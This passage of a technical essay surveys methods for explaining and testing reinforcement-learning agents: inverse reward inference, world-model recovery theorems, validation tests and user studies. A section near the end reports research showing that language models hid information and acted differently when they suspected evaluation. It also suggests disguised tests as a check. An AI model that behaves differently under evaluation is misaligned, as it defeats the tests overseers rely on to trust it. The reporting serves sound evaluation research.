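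The Markov chains described earlier can help to find attractors. Bewley and colleagues mention that standard methods can analyse an abstract chain's convergence, stability and cycles. For example, a group of abstract states that the chain never leaves is a candidate attractor. But a box covering leans from 20 to 30 degrees would contain some poles that recover and others that fall. The chain would represent the outcome as random, although in still air the exact lean determines it. Before relying on such an analysis, the explainer should start new runs from several points in each box and check that runs from the same box end in the same place.

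Covering the whole state space this way is practical only for small systems. Twenty state variables with ten values each give 10²⁰ starting states. Random sampling can still bound the overall failure rate. If 300 runs from randomly chosen states all recover, the explainer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of starts drawn in the same way would fail, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This bound does not show where the remaining failures are, and some could lie in a narrow region that the agent often passes through. Training a hostile environment, as Saulières and colleagues do, could find such regions more efficiently than random sampling. For recurrent networks, researchers with access to the weights can also look for fixed points of the internal state.

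## Inferring goals and knowledge from behaviour

An agent doesn't always end up where it was trying to go. The robot that always drives towards the farther charger runs out of power in the middle of the track, without reaching either charger. People usually explain such behaviour by describing the agent's goal and what it knows about its surroundings. A log contains neither, so an explainer has to infer them.

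*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) relates an agent's environment, goal and policy. Someone who knows any two can try to infer the third. Planning finds a policy from the environment and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the environment and the policy. The paper's method infers the environment from the policy and the goals.

### Recovering a cost function

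Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour a good choice. The first methods chose the reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. Most later ones assume that the agent is *noisily rational*, meaning it chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(value). Such an agent would pick an option worth 2 over an option worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time. This assumption allows for random slips, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that an agent that keeps making the same mistake distorts the inference.

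Control engineers call their version inverse optimal control, and they usually look for a cost that the controller minimises. Suppose the pole's controller minimises the total of q·x² + r·u² over a long run, where q is the penalty on leaning and r the penalty on pushing. If the gain k is the best possible one, then

q/r = k·(1 − a·c)/(b·c), where c = a − b·k

Here c is the factor by which the lean shrinks at each step. With k = 0.8, c is 0.7 for both the falling pole and the self-righting pole, which is why their logs were identical. But q/r is 0.53 for the falling pole and 1.69 for the self-righting one. The same controller seems to give avoiding a lean about three times as much weight with the self-righting pole, so an explainer who assumes the wrong environment will also infer the wrong goal.

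The formula also assumes that the controller is optimal. A controller with k = 0.3 keeps the falling pole up, but the formula gives a slightly negative q, as if the controller preferred the pole to lean. A more natural explanation is that the controller is weaker than optimal.

Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, explain a black-box controller by recovering a cost function from its behaviour. They record runs near one operating point, such as a pendulum close to upright. If they don't know the equations of the system under control, they fit a linear model to the same data. They then search for the weights on errors and effort whose optimal controller would produce runs as close as possible to the recorded ones. These weights describe the trade-off implied by the controller's reactions, whereas LIME would show how strongly it reacts to each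 input.

They tested the method on model predictive controllers, which plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. These controllers have known cost settings, so Porcari and colleagues could compare the recovered weights with the true ones. The first system had two state variables, and the recovered weights on effort stayed close to the true value of 1. The weights on the state errors did not always match:

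| | First state variable | Second state variable |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's actual settings | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Recovered, planning 10 steps ahead | 0.265 | 0.112 |
| Recovered, planning 5 steps ahead | 0.014 | 0.041 |

The controller that plans only 5 steps ahead behaves like a far-sighted one that puts little weight on errors, and more weight on the second variable than on the first. Runs computed from the recovered weights match its behaviour better than runs of a far-sighted controller with the true settings. The recovered weights therefore summarise the controller's behaviour well, but they are a poor guide to what its designers set it to minimise.

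The second test used a pendulum and a controller with weights of 1,000 on the angle, 100 on the speed and 1 on effort. Near upright, the method recovered 11.7 for the angle and 28.3 for the speed, plus a term of 18.2 that links the two. Near horizontal, it recovered 12.9, 19.2 and 12.4. Porcari and colleagues say that the weights are larger near upright, which is true of the speed and linking terms, but the angle weight is slightly smaller there. They conclude that the controller penalises effort less near upright, which makes physical sense because it takes more force to hold a pendulum horizontal.

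Porcari and colleagues also repeated the search without the linking term. The weight on the angle near upright rose from 11.7 to 63.9, although the resulting runs fitted the data less well. A reader who used the weight to measure the angle's importance to the controller would get very different answers from the two versions. The method is intended for controllers built from data, but they have not tested it on one, so how well it works for a learned policy is still unknown.

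### What further environments can settle

Multiplying every cost by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, so Porcari and colleagues fix the weight on effort at 1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann, following Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, call this *representational* ambiguity and consider it harmless because the order of preference stays the same.

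Amin and Singh's other category is *experimental* ambiguity, where two rewards favour the same policy in one environment but different policies in another. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's summary, an explainer can remove this ambiguity by observing optimal policies across a class of environments that covers all possible transition dynamics. In practice, a few well-chosen environments may be enough to separate the goals the explainer has in mind. For example, an agent that really had a trade-off of 0.53 between leaning and effort would reduce its gain from 0.8 to about 0.38 once it had adapted to the self-righting pole, while a fixed rule would keep its gain at 0.8.

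A well-known example comes from Langosco and colleagues' 2022 work on *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Suppose an agent learns to play a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "go right" then call for the same actions, so no amount of data from those levels can distinguish them. If someone moves the coin, the agent's behaviour shows which description is better without anyone looking inside the network.

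Someone has to think of moving the coin, however. The test for the controlled variable has the same limitation, since it can only compare variables that the experimenter has thought of. Moving the coin also leaves several explanations open. An agent that runs past it might be heading for the wall at the end of the level, or for any part of the level it hasn't seen yet. It might also want the coin but fail to recognise it away from the wall. In that last case, the agent has the intended goal but pursues it badly.

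### When the agent may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this kind of doubt is much harder to remove. They split an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. The explainer observes only the resulting policy, p(R), and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same one. Each row of this table describes an agent that acts exactly like the pole's controller with k = 0.8:

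| What the agent is rewarded for | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| Keeping the pole upright with little effort | It picks the best action |
| The exact opposite | It picks the worst action |
| Pushing with −0.8 times the lean | It picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing | It pushes with −0.8 times the lean, whatever the reward |

Observing an agent in more environments can't show whether it does what is best for a reward function R or what is worst for −R, because both agents behave the same way everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner (the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy).

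Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two rows of the table. Simplicity here is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program also determines the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. The last two rows need only a few extra lines on top of the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations. Changing two signs turns the first row into the second and hardly affects the program's length.

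Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer than these trivial ones. It has to specify how strong each of the agent's biases is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. This part of the argument is informal. They acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest.

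Behaviour and simplicity therefore can't settle the matter without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, assuming that an agent usually picks better actions over worse ones would rule out the second row. Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking of machines that learn what people want. People explaining an artificial agent often have more evidence, because the developers may know what reward they used in training and whether the agent's score improved. But that evidence comes from training records, and even a known training reward doesn't show which goal the agent learned, as the coin example illustrates.

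All four rows predict the same pushes, so the choice among them matters only if someone uses the inferred reward for something other than predicting the pole's controller, such as training a second agent. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever the second agent does, its loss will be at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward compatible with the controller's behaviour.

### Measuring goal-directedness

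Someone explaining an agent may also want to know how strongly its behaviour suggests that it has any goal at all. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) base a measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their score is how much better the agent's behaviour can be predicted by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it acts at random.

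Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To avoid assuming that the mouse is perfectly competent, they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which has the same exponential form as the noisily rational agent above. They then keep the policy that best predicts the mouse. The score is

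average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/number of actions)

In this case the best prediction is that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability of its actions is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible value for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from it would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would give the second mouse a negative score, but they use the unsigned one for simplicity.

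Multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't change the score, and a goal that the agent can't influence always gets zero. In tasks with several decisions, the terms for each decision add up, so the maximum score grows with the length of the task. A high score in a long task may therefore mean less than the same score in a short one.

If nobody knows the goal, the method searches a class of reward functions, such as those a small neural network can represent, and reports the highest score it finds. The search can miss the best reward function, so the reported score is only a lower bound on the maximum for that class.

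They tested both versions in a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as they made the agent's actions more random. In a second experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but they enlarged the goal from one square to a strip along the edges. The score for the true reward fell, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score from the search stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares explained its behaviour better than the real one. The search can therefore find a goal that predicts behaviour well but differs from the reward the agent was optimising.

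The measure depends heavily on which variables the explainer considers. Every deterministic policy looks fully goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. If the agent is pursuing a variable that the explainer left out, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. Calculating the score requires running other policies in the environment, so an explainer with only a log can't do it.

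*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes comparing two ways of sampling policies, one of which favours goal-directed policies more than the other. A policy's score is its likelihood under the method that favours goal-directed policies more, divided by its likelihood under the other. In the simplest sampling method, every policy is equally likely. So far, these measures are more useful for making the question precise than for assessing a large agent. MacDermott and colleagues describe their own experiments as preliminary and warn that the calculation may be infeasible in complex environments.

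### Recovering the environment from the policy

An explainer who knows the agent's goals can use its policy to find out what it must have learned about its environment, but the policy for one goal isn't enough. With q/r at 0.53, a gain of 0.8 is best for the falling pole, but also for a pole with a of about 1.32 and b of about 1.03. If the agent can be given a goal that penalises leaning twice as heavily, its new gain shows which pole it learned, because the best gain rises to 0.98 for the falling pole and only to 0.90 for the other.

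Richens and colleagues therefore study agents that accept many different goals as input. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "get to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states, and its transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent can observe every state and can reach it from any other.

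Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy alone determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

They obtain the estimate by asking the agent either-or questions. Suppose a delivery robot skids in 30 per cent of its attempts to cross a patch of ice. The explainer gives it a choice between two goals. It can beep and then skid at most k times in ten crossings, or it can flash its lights and then skid more than k times. A good agent goes for whichever is more likely, so its first action shows which one that is:

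| k | At most k skids | More than k skids | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Flash |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Flash |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Beep |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Beep |

The robot switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10, or 0.3. The explainer needs only the first action for each question, so the robot never has to cross the ice during the test.

Ten crossings give only a rough estimate, because a robot that skids 35 per cent of the time would also switch at k = 3. The robot's mistakes add to the error. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot could choose to beep at k = 2, since a 38 per cent chance is more than half of 62 per cent. The estimate would then be 0.2.

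A test with N crossings uses goals of depth 2N + 1, so 25 crossings require a depth of n = 51. At that depth, if P = 0.5 and the agent never does worse than the best possible policy, the error is at most 0.1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would require an agent that can handle goals of depth 5,001. For any failure rate below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the depth grows, so even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it stays within that rate on very long sequences of sub-goals.

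The bound is much less informative for rare events. If P = 0.01 and n = 51, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability. An estimate of zero would fall within the bound, so an agent can meet the standard without having learned that the event ever happens. This matters for safety, because a robot that falls once in a hundred steps will probably fall within minutes.

The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of a *myopic* agent, which is optimal only for goals about the very next state, puts no limits on P. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, so it would act the same whether two actions had success rates of 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10 per cent.

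### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes in any given state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities:

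| Maximum depth parameter in the test | 500 training steps | 5,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked fairly well for the agents with more training. For those trained for only 500 steps, deeper goals hardly reduced the error, probably because the agents had a poor model of the environment.

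These averages are hard to judge without a baseline. Guessing a probability of zero for every transition would give an average error of 0.05 over all 20 next states, or at least 0.2 over only those that can occur. Richens and colleagues describe their average as covering all combinations of state, action and outcome. If that includes impossible outcomes, only the agents with about 5,000 or more training steps did better than this baseline.

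The agents in this experiment were also model-based, although the recovery method had no access to their models. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model the designers built in. It doesn't test the theorem's more surprising implication, that a capable agent trained without an explicit model must have learned one anyway.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof covers only agents that always act the same way in the same situation and can see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. With a randomised agent, the explainer has to find out which first action is more probable, for example by repeating each question many times. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time can choose between the two goals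 at random, and its first action then reveals nothing.

Cifuentes's guarantee is also weaker than the original theorem's. For 25 attempts and a failure rate of zero, the bound on the error is about 0.18 if P = 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the original. If P = 0.01, the bound is about 0.08, which is eight times P.

Under the theorem's extension to hidden states, an agent's policy reveals the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually come back to the right state and try the action again, without knowing that it has done so. It only has to get its first action right, which shows which goal it considers more likely. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the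 probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalised for taking too long.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goals in the original proof list every order of successes and failures, so they become extremely long as the number of attempts grows. The new goals offer just two sequences, such as one success or two failures in a row. If an optimal agent goes for the single success, P must be at least about 0.38, where P equals (1 − P)². Other numbers of successes and failures narrow the range further. For deterministic agents, the error of this method falls faster with depth than the original bound does.

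### Encoding a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could in principle store the right action for every goal and history in an enormous table. The either-or questions would recover the same model from that table, even though looking up an answer involves no planning. Finding out whether an agent plans requires evidence from inside it. Researchers have such evidence for an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, although Richens and colleagues think some evidence of this kind risks circular reasoning.

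The recovered model may also differ from what the agent believes. The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so it shows what the agent must have learned about it. Richens and colleagues suggest a variant that instead assumes the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs. The same questions then recover those beliefs, including false ones. However, an agent that knows its environment well but plans badly may satisfy neither assumption, and the method could then miss much of what it knows.

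The theorem gives no reason to expect a world model in an agent with a single goal, even if the agent is very successful. Richens and colleagues argue that the *good regulator theorem*, a 1970 result from control theory, shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller must act deterministically, although it is often taken to show that the controller must contain a model of the system it controls. If acting deterministically were enough to count as a model, a controller that did the same thing in every state would qualify. A controller that only multiplies the lean by −0.8 keeps the falling pole up without predicting anything, and it behaves exactly like one that predicts the next lean before choosing the same push.

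## Testing an explanation before relying on it

However an agent computes its actions, a good explanation should let someone predict them in situations that the explainer didn't use to build it.

Researchers often skip this check. Saulières counts 238 papers that fall directly within explainable reinforcement learning. Only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method, and only 55 include a user study. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite an earlier survey that found 16 user studies among 74 papers, which is about the same proportion. Anyone who plans to rely on an explanation may therefore have to test it themselves:

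| Test | The explanation fails if |
|---|---|
| Write down its predictions and the largest acceptable error | It predicts nothing that could turn out false |
| Start the agent from states that the explainer never used | The error is too large, either overall or in any group of states that matters |
| Run the surrogate in the loop | It ends up somewhere else, however well its single actions match |
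| Change the environment | The agent responds differently from the prediction |
| Repeat with new random seeds and new data | The main claims change |
| Compare it with an uninformative explanation in the same format | It does no better |
| Explain an agent with a planted defect | It misses the defect, or reports the same defect in a sound agent |

### From predictions to failures

"The controller keeps the pole stable" can hardly fail a test, because it doesn't specify how fast the pole recovers or from which leans. Suppose instead that an explainer has a log of the falling pole with leans of up to 6 degrees, and concludes that the controller pushes with −0.8 times the lean. If so, every lean should shrink to 0.7 of its value in one step. The tester might accept an error of 0.2 degrees per step, and require the pole to recover from every start for which the explanation predicts recovery.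 Setting these limits before the test is important, because afterwards it is easy to decide that a result was close enough.

The new data should come from whole runs that the explainer hasn't seen. Setting aside random steps from the old runs isn't enough, since each step closely resembles its neighbours. If the pole starts at 10 degrees, the explanation predicts a lean of 7 degrees after one step, but the real pole moves to 8.5 because of the controller's limit of 5. The explanation fails for large leans, and the tester should report the error for these separately, because an average over all runs can hide it. The explainer can then add the limit to the explanation, but the corrected version should be tested from new starting states, because the old ones were used to correct it.

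The next test is to run the surrogate in the loop and compare its path with the agent's. From 30 degrees, a surrogate without the limit brings the pole upright, while the real controller lets it fall. In a noisy environment, two runs of the same agent also diverge, so the tester should first measure by how much. The surrogate fails if it differs from the agent by clearly more than that.

Changing the environment can separate explanations that otherwise make the same predictions. "It pushes with −0.8 times the lean" and "it cuts the lean by 30 per cent at every step" are both true for small leans of the falling pole. If the tester halves the motor's effect, the first predicts that a lean of 5 degrees will shrink to 4.5, and the second that it will shrink to 3.5. The lean actually shrinks to 4.5 degrees, so the second explanation fails. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* used the same approach to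 test claims based on saliency maps. The most useful changes are those that make rival explanations' predictions differ.

Repeating the analysis shows how much of the explanation depends on chance. Two decision trees fitted to different samples of the same log may choose nearly the same actions but split first on different variables. That result would support the trees' predictions, but not a claim that the agent considers speed before lean. If the claim is about a training method rather than one agent, the tester also has to train several agents with different random seeds.

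An explanation method's settings can matter as much as the data. Huber tried 4,918 combinations of settings for five methods that make saliency maps by altering parts of the image. No method did well on all his measures, and the results depended on whether a method blacked out, greyed or blurred the pixels. He warns against adjusting the settings by hand until the maps look reasonable, because a convincing map may not match what the agent uses.

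### An empty explanation and a broken agent

Scoring an uninformative explanation, such as a saliency map of random numbers, shows how good a score is possible without any knowledge of the agent. Huber included random maps in an *insertion* test, which starts from a completely altered image and restores the pixels in order of their supposed importance. If a map is right, the network's output should recover quickly.

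One version of the test replaced pixels with random values and measured the agent's preference for its chosen action. In two of the four games, the random maps scored higher than every real method, with 0.40 against a best of 0.38 in Frostbite and 0.89 against 0.87 in Space Invaders. Scores varied so much from state to state that these gaps mean little, but a useful map should clearly beat random numbers. When Huber changed how two of the methods altered the image, both beat the random maps in these games. A tester can compare a written explanation with one written for a different agent.

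A tester can plant a defect to check whether the explanation would reveal a problem. Suppose the tester changes the pole's controller so that it doesn't push when the lean is between 12 and 14 degrees. The falling pole still recovers from 11 degrees, but it never comes upright from 15, because a push at just over 14 degrees reduces the lean only to about 12.9 degrees, where the controller doesn't push and the lean grows again. If the explanation is that this pole recovers from any lean below 25 degrees, it has missed the defect.

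The person who prepares the explanation shouldn't know which agent has the defect. The defect should also resemble the faults the tester worries about, because finding one kind of fault doesn't show that the method can find others. Elashkin and Grumberg ran a rough version of this test when they explained an untrained taxi agent that drove into a wall. They also report states in their empty-room task where the agent would run into a wall if it faced another way, a flaw that standard evaluation had not revealed.

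### What clean runs are worth

The earlier calculation for 300 clean runs works for any number. If an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, the probability that N independent runs all succeed is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If an agent fails independently with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs is about e^(−pN), which falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after N clean runs is therefore about 3/N, or 0.1 per cent for 3,000 runs. A single failure in those 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent. The same calculation gives a bound on the explanation's error rate if we count each run it predicted wrongly as a failure.

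The bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the data, and even a low rate can matter in heavy use. An agent that fails in 0.1 per cent of runs and makes 10,000 runs a day will fail about ten times a day. To support a failure rate below one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

The runs also have to be independent, so 3,000 steps of one run count as one run. If someone changes the agent after a failure, the count starts again.

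The bound covers only the conditions the tester sampled. If all 3,000 runs start below 20 degrees in still air, the falling pole will recover every time. But if one in 100 starts in real use is above 25 degrees, the failure rate is 1 per cent, ten times the bound. In general, if a share q of real runs falls outside the tested conditions, the tests support an overall bound of only about 3/N + q.

### Agents that act differently under test

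The calculation also assumes that the agent acts the same way in tests as in use. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars switched on their full emission controls only during the test, and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed this, and would have lowered the bound only for cars in the laboratory.

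Learned systems can show a similar difference without anyone programming it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert actions by language models, such as hiding relevant information from the user. Training against this behaviour reduced its rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and the experiments gave causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

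A controller that receives only the pole's lean has much less information for recognising a test. But an agent can act differently during a test without anything like awareness. For example, a robot trained on both simulated and real camera images may respond differently to the simulator's cleaner pictures.

An agent with a fixed policy can behave systematically differently in tests and in real use only if its inputs, current or earlier, also differ. The tester can therefore train a classifier to distinguish recordings of tests from recordings of real use. If the classifier succeeds, the agent could in principle make the same distinction, and the 3/N bound may not apply to real use. If it fails, the agent may still be responding to a cue that the classifier missed. A more direct check is to disguise some tests as ordinary work. If the agent behaves differently in these, the undisguised tests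 are not a safe guide to how it will act in use.

### Whether people can use the explanation

An explanation can pass all these tests and still mislead its readers. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend testing what people can do with an explanation as well as asking what they think of it. They also recommend including a group that gets no explanation. Participants can predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or say what change would make it act differently. Each task has drawbacks. The next action may be easy to guess, and predicting it shows little about an agent that takes thousands of steps. A counterfactual explanation may already contain the answer to the last task.

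*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of why a team of agents had not completed a task. Participants saw one map with the failed task and the explanation, then made a prediction on a second map. The study counted correct predictions separately from participants' ratings of the explanation. Participants made more correct predictions with the new explanations than with the baseline.

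In the first of his three user studies, Huber tested whether saliency maps add anything to video clips. The 133 participants watched three agents play Pacman. One had the normal reward, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS clips or clips of randomly chosen moments, with or without overlaid saliency maps. They first chose the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for correct choices and losing them for wrong ones. Then, from each pair of agents, they picked the one they wanted to play on their behalf. Satisfaction is the average rating out of 5 after the first task.

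| Clips shown | Points for objects | Better agent picked | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random, with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS, with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Without saliency maps, the HIGHLIGHTS group did significantly better than the random group on both tasks. The random group did little better than guessing when comparing agents. Adding the maps didn't significantly improve performance on either task. Among participants shown random clips, those who also saw maps scored only half as high for objects, although they were about as satisfied. Huber tested only whether the maps helped, so the lower score doesn't establish that they did harm.

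The maps also came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses the network's internals, so access to the weights did not guarantee a more useful explanation. In the first task, fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers mentioned the maps. A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the maps with a breakdown of the agent's expected reward into its sources. Huber concluded that this breakdown worked better than explanations added after training, but designers have to build it into the agent.

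Towers and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation with 100 participants. They trained Ms. Pacman agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose lives as quickly as possible. Participants saw a game state with an explanation and had to identify the agent's goal. They answered four questions for each kind of explanation, and would get 25 per cent right on average by guessing.

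| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they answered correctly only about half as often with the description. The forecast ranked second in accuracy but last in rated understanding. Participants' confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to accuracy. With the description of the next action, answers they marked "very confident" were correct only 21 per cent of the time, although with the video, more confident answers tended to be more accurate.

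The agent that tried to lose lives is a good example of a planted defect. With the reward forecast, participants identified it about half the time, probably because it was the only agent with negative rewards. They averaged only about 30 per cent on the other three goals. With the saliency map, they most often thought the life-losing agent was trying to eat dots.

Every group in the study received an explanation, so there was no baseline group without one. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a description of the next action can sometimes serve as that baseline, and the saliency map did slightly worse than this description. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, that the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions, and that the agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly.

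People may also be satisfied with explanations that contain almost no information. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical retirees to claim US Social Security benefits. After each of ten practice cases, a third got an informative explanation, such as that people with long lives should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third got an empty one, such as that the best age produces the most benefits, and the rest got none. In a later test without explanations, the average error was 2.52 years for the group that had been given informative explanations, 3.05 for the group given empty ones and 2.87 for the group given none.

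The informative group did significantly better than the group given empty explanations, but not significantly better than the group given none. Satisfaction with the software agent was equivalent in the two groups that received explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, but the evidence for this only just passed the usual statistical threshold. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers that used chess puzzles, also found no significant difference in satisfaction. Both studies tested whether people learned a task from an adviser, which is easier to measure than whether they understood the adviser.

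Participants' ratings of explanations remain common in studies of control agents. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated diagrams of the causes behind an agent's actions at an average of 4.63 for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for reliability. These scores suggest that people may be willing to use the diagrams, but they don't measure whether people would correctly predict what the agents do.

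## What input-output data cannot settle

An explanation may predict an agent's actions correctly in every situation without showing how the agent computes them. Suppose a controller reads the pole's lean as y and pushes with

u = −0.5y

A second controller sends the same reading along two paths and adds the results:

u = −0.8y + 0.3y

The two controllers push equally hard at every lean, so they are functionally equivalent. Any model-agnostic method must therefore explain them the same way and can't determine which one is balancing the pole.

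The difference matters when something inside the controller changes. If an engineer cuts the path that carries 0.3y, the second controller pushes with −0.8y, and the pole's lean shrinks to 0.7 of its value at each step instead of 0.85. If the −0.8y path breaks instead, the controller pushes with +0.3y, in the wrong direction, and the lean grows by 25 per cent at each step. The first controller has only one path, so neither prediction applies to it.

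Further training also affects the two controllers differently. Gradient-based training changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the error. All three weights multiply the same reading, so a training step that moves the first controller's weight from −0.5 to −0.55 also moves the second controller's weights from −0.8 to −0.85 and from 0.3 to 0.25. The second controller's push therefore changes from −0.5y to −0.6y, twice as much as the first controller's.

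Exact equivalence, where two agents behave identically in every possible situation, is the only obstacle that no behavioural data can remove. The reward ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe is an example, since different planner-reward pairs produce the same policy. Two agents may also agree only in the situations tested so far, and then better tests can separate them, as the test signal separated the falling pole from the self-righting one. Or they may differ only in situations so rare that finding one would take too many queries. A tester who has found no difference usually can't tell which of these three cases applies.

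### Machines in closed boxes

The mathematician Edward Moore worked out much of the theory of exact equivalence in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He considered machines with finitely many internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the experimenter sees only the outputs.

Suppose two robot vacuum cleaners both turn round at every second bump. The first stores only whether the number of bumps so far is odd or even. The second counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and starts again, turning round whenever the count reaches 2 or returns to 0. The second robot responds to any future series of bumps in the same way whether its count is 0 or 2, and the same is true of counts 1 and 3. No experiment from outside can therefore reveal that it has four internal states rather than two.

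Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, state the general rule for deterministic machines. If b(x,w) is the output of a machine that starts in state x and receives the input sequence w, then two states x and y are equivalent when

b(x,w) = b(y,w) for every input sequence w

Merging all equivalent states gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour. For both robots, that machine is the odd-even version. Any two machines with the same complete behaviour reduce to the same smallest machine, apart from the names of the states. This is true even if one of them looks up every response in a huge table.

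Behaviour can settle some questions about an agent's internals. Any robot that turns round at every second bump needs at least two states, because it has to remember whether the last bump was odd or even. The smallest machine that reproduces an agent's behaviour gives a lower limit on the agent's memory, but it doesn't show how the agent stores that memory or what else it stores.

The result also depends on what counts as an output. A robot that looks up its response and one that calculates it may choose the same actions but take different amounts of time, so measuring response times might distinguish them. Kanai and Ma, who study whether a simulated brain could be conscious, think a purely external description leaves out too much. They propose comparing systems by how changes inside them affect both internal and external measurements.

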